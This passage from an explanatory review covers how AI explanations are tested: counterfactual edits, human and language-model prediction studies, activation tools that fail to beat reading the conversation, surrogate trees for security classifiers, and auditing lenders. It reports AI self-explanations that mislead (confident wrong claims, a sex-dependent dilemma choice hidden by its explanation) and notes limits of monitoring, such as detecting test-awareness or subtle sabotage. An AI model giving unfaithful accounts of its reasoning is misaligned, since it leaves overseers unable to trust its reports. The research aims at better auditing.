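If a changed input is too different from the original, the test no longer measures the explanation. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model says it compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to decide that the hummingbird is heavier. That explanation may be faithful, but it doesn't help predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Artificial edits can also produce impossible cases, such as patients whose medical details contradict each other. Mayne and colleagues avoid both problems by using pairs of real records that differ in at most two features.

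*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a single run is not definitive evidence. A tester should run the original and the changed prompt many times each and compare how often the answer occurs.

### Do explanations help people?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first human tests that isolated the effect of explanations on people's predictions of a model's output. In some earlier studies, participants predicted the output for the same input that the explanation described, so the explanation often gave away the answer. Hase and Bansal showed people explanations for some inputs and tested them on other inputs, or on changed versions of the ones explained. They also used equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so that participants couldn't do well by working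 out the true answer themselves.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and of models that classified whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, they predicted the output correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes.

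Only two of the five kinds of explanation showed a clear benefit in any test. LIME raised participants' accuracy on income data by 11.3 points (±8.8). Explanations that compared an input with a typical example raised their accuracy on changed inputs by 9.5 points (±8.6). Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, of which one on average would look significant by chance, so neither result is secure. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

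A newer study, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found a smaller benefit. In it, 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes/no answers to altered questions, with and without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of about 14 correct answers out of 700, which could be due to chance. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People who rely on such explanations may therefore become much more confident in their predictions without becoming much more accurate.

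The results also depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the alteration changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when it overturned an assumption in the original question. The effect of explanations on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of six.

### Language models as predictors

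Language models are much cheaper to use as predictors than people, but they may respond to explanations differently. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved two language models' predictions by about 15 and 31 points on average, compared with two points for people. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's yes/no prediction matched the human prediction only about 60% of the time.

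A language model can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that classifies biographies by occupation. The classifier got half the test inputs wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when they were given only the task and the class names. They seem to have done the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

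The quality of the explanation made surprisingly little difference to predictors' accuracy. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked the "dentist" class to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against that class. Predictors averaged 71.2% accuracy with either method.

Researchers can block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", but predictors then benefit from any explanation that reveals which class is which. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that revealed only this, for example by linking one label to the word "surgeon". It scored higher than every real explanation of the same type, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy in the comparison, using several predictors, and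 choosing tasks that the predictors can't easily solve themselves. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

Another control is a real explanation of an unrelated decision. If it raises the score as much as the matching explanation does, the gain doesn't come from information about the decision.

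#### Models explaining themselves

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models that explained their own answers to questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. On 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations improved the accuracy of five predictor models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points on average, closing 11% to 37% of the gap to a perfect score. The predictors improved more with a model's own explanation than with an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to make the wrong prediction.

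Karvonen and colleagues got a less favourable result in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. Two models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because of the tasks, since a patient's record offers fewer possible reasons than a long conversation.

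### Testing activation tools on natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues mainly set out to test tools that read a model's activations. They first needed behaviours that nobody had planted, and reliable evidence of what caused them.

The researchers ran each target model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged unexpected behaviour. It then edited the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and collected 30 new responses to each version. Another model counted how often the behaviour occurred.

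In one case, the open model Gemma 3 27B had to explain the function randomNum(max, min). The code multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so for 10 and 2 it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made such a mistake in only one of 30. The original names apparently led Gemma to misread the code.

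The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were not easy to spot, because each came from an idea the investigator had thought worth testing. The main test for Gemma used 1,294 claims, after the researchers removed those with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that didn't repeat.

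A predictor model took the conversation and a claim as input and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the chance that a random true claim received a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

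| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

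The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case, the NLA descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped it from looking up xqc. But the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter.

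#### Why the tools did not help

The tools' output almost always mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but NLA descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. Nobody had trained these tools to report causes, so they might omit a causal link even if the activations contained it. Researchers could test this by training a tool on the results of the prompt edits.

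The other possibility is that activations hold little information about what would have happened with a different prompt. An activation records what the network computed for one input, but the network's response to another input also depends on its weights. The two lenders' networks described earlier have the same two neurons but refuse at different totals. For an applicant with a missed payment and a large loan, these neurons have the same activations in both networks, and both networks refuse. Only one would still refuse if the loan were small, and nobody could tell which from those activations.

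A further experiment somewhat supports this second possibility. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. A model should have had an advantage in predicting itself if its internal states held usable information about its response to other prompts. The evidence is weak, though, because a model might need more training before it could use such information.

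The result doesn't cover methods that alter activations, such as suppressing a feature or steering a model with an edited description. The researchers excluded these because changing a model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor is supposed to predict.

Defenders of activation tools could reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had supposedly done this, including the one where Claude answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped the models. Even so, an auditor should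 ask a language model for its guesses first, since that takes almost no effort.

### Shortcuts in network-security classifiers

Surrogate trees have been more successful at identifying faults that researchers could then confirm. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) extracted trees from published classifiers of internet traffic, then changed the traffic to test whether the classifiers depended on what the trees showed.

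The clearest case was a random forest trained to recognise 13 kinds of attack. One of them was Heartbleed, which tricks a server into sending back the contents of its memory. The extracted tree identified every Heartbleed attack by checking the size of the server's largest reply. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's replies worked almost as well, because the attackers in the training data had never closed their connections. This suggested that the forest had learned quirks of a few recordings and might miss a Heartbleed attack that closed its connection. The researchers generated 1,000 such attacks, and the forest detected none of them.

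The test confirmed the suspicion but contradicted the tree's rule. The server's largest replies were about as big in these attacks as in the old ones, so the tree would have flagged all 1,000 new attacks. The tree had led the researchers to a real weakness, but its account of how the forest recognised the attack was incomplete.

The same thing happened with a neural network that reads the first 784 bytes of each session to distinguish traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic. A tree with three questions, each about a single byte, agreed with the neural network on every test case. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same byte position held different kinds of information in the two groups. The tree separated the groups using this difference, which had nothing to do with VPNs.

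If the tree were right, changing those three bytes to imitate ordinary traffic would have made the network misclassify every VPN session. That did not happen, as the F1 scores in the table show. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Bytes changed | Network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three bytes in the tree | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
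| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference to the network, even though the tree had perfect fidelity. Changing more of the opening bytes did, and with the first 128 changed, the network performed little better than chance. The network apparently relied on many clues in the headers, while the tree used only three, which were enough to reproduce the network's answers. Scrambling 128 bytes might also disrupt a network that didn't normally depend on them, so scrambling 128 later bytes would have been a useful comparison.

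A third classifier looked for port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for ways in. Its tree suggested that it recognised a scan by the absence of a second packet. It caught only 14% of the scans in real traffic from a university campus, where most scans did have a second packet. This is weaker evidence than the Heartbleed test, because the researchers used the tree to explain the result after seeing it. The classifier also missed all 1,344 attempts to overload a server, so it may have failed on campus traffic for other reasons too.

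### When the explanation comes from an interested party

A lender that has to explain its model to a regulator has an incentive to make the explanation look favourable. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) shows that whoever controls the sample used to fit a surrogate tree can make a biased model look fairer than it is.

An auditor should therefore draw the sample independently, for example from all applications received in the past year. The auditor also needs to know that the model answering the queries is the one that decides real cases. A simple check is to resubmit some old applications and compare the answers with the recorded decisions, provided the lender hasn't updated the model since.

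The auditor can then compare approval rates by group directly, as in the earlier loan example, overall and among applicants with similar incomes and debts. Wilhelm and Zweig note that if a model never approves anyone from one group, the auditor will see this in the approval rates on random data, no matter how far down the tree splits on group.

A changed-attribute test checks whether a model uses a characteristic directly. The auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the applicant's recorded sex, and compares the decisions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single reversal proves that recorded sex can affect a decision. The number of reversals in a large sample shows how often it does. But a model that doesn't use recorded sex may still use something associated with it, such as part-time work. The group comparison can reveal this even when the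 changed-attribute test finds no reversals.

Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. The first explanation gave no reason to suspect that sex mattered. In the researchers' tests on income predictions, though, highly misleading explanations were no more likely with changes to sex or race than with other changes, but were about 1.4 times as likely with changes to education.

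All these checks require at least the ability to query the model, so an auditor who receives only a finished tree or report can't do any of them. A regulator should therefore ask for access to the model as well as the explanation. Past decisions, training data and the model's internals would allow further checks.

### Who checks the explainer?

If the explainer is itself a large neural network, its explanations may need explaining too. A third model could check the explainer, but someone would then have to check the third model.

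Counterfactual tests let people check an explanation without trusting or understanding the explainer, just as they can judge a weather forecaster by comparing forecasts with the weather. If an explainer proposes that Gemma misread the code because of the names "max" and "min", anyone can rename them and count the mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their results would be valid however capable or unreliable the investigator was, because they came from rerunning the target model.

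This test stops working when nobody can easily tell what the target model did. An approval or refusal needs no interpretation, but someone has to read a long answer to decide whether it contains the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave this job to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which brings back part of the original problem. It is a smaller problem here because Sonnet only had to answer a fixed yes/no question about each response, and a person could check a sample of its answers by hand. Checking would be much harder if the question were, for example, whether a long piece of code contained subtle sabotage.

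Random testing can also miss rare behaviour. If an explanation correctly predicts the model's answers to 300 random inputs, an auditor can be 95% confident that it is wrong on no more than about 1% of similar inputs. But if the model has a hidden behaviour that appears on one input in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that none of the 300 will trigger it. Auditors can look for likely triggers instead of sampling at random, but they have to think of the right ones. If they rely on the explainer to choose the inputs, the test again depends on trusting the explainer.

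Some claims make no prediction that anyone can check. Suppose an activation reader reports that a model privately recognised a safety test, but the model would have behaved the same way if it hadn't. Researchers could not then test the report by changing the prompt and observing what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that activation tools are most valuable in such cases, where no other method can check them. A good record on checkable claims would give some reason to believe uncheckable ones, but only if the explainer is about as reliable on both.
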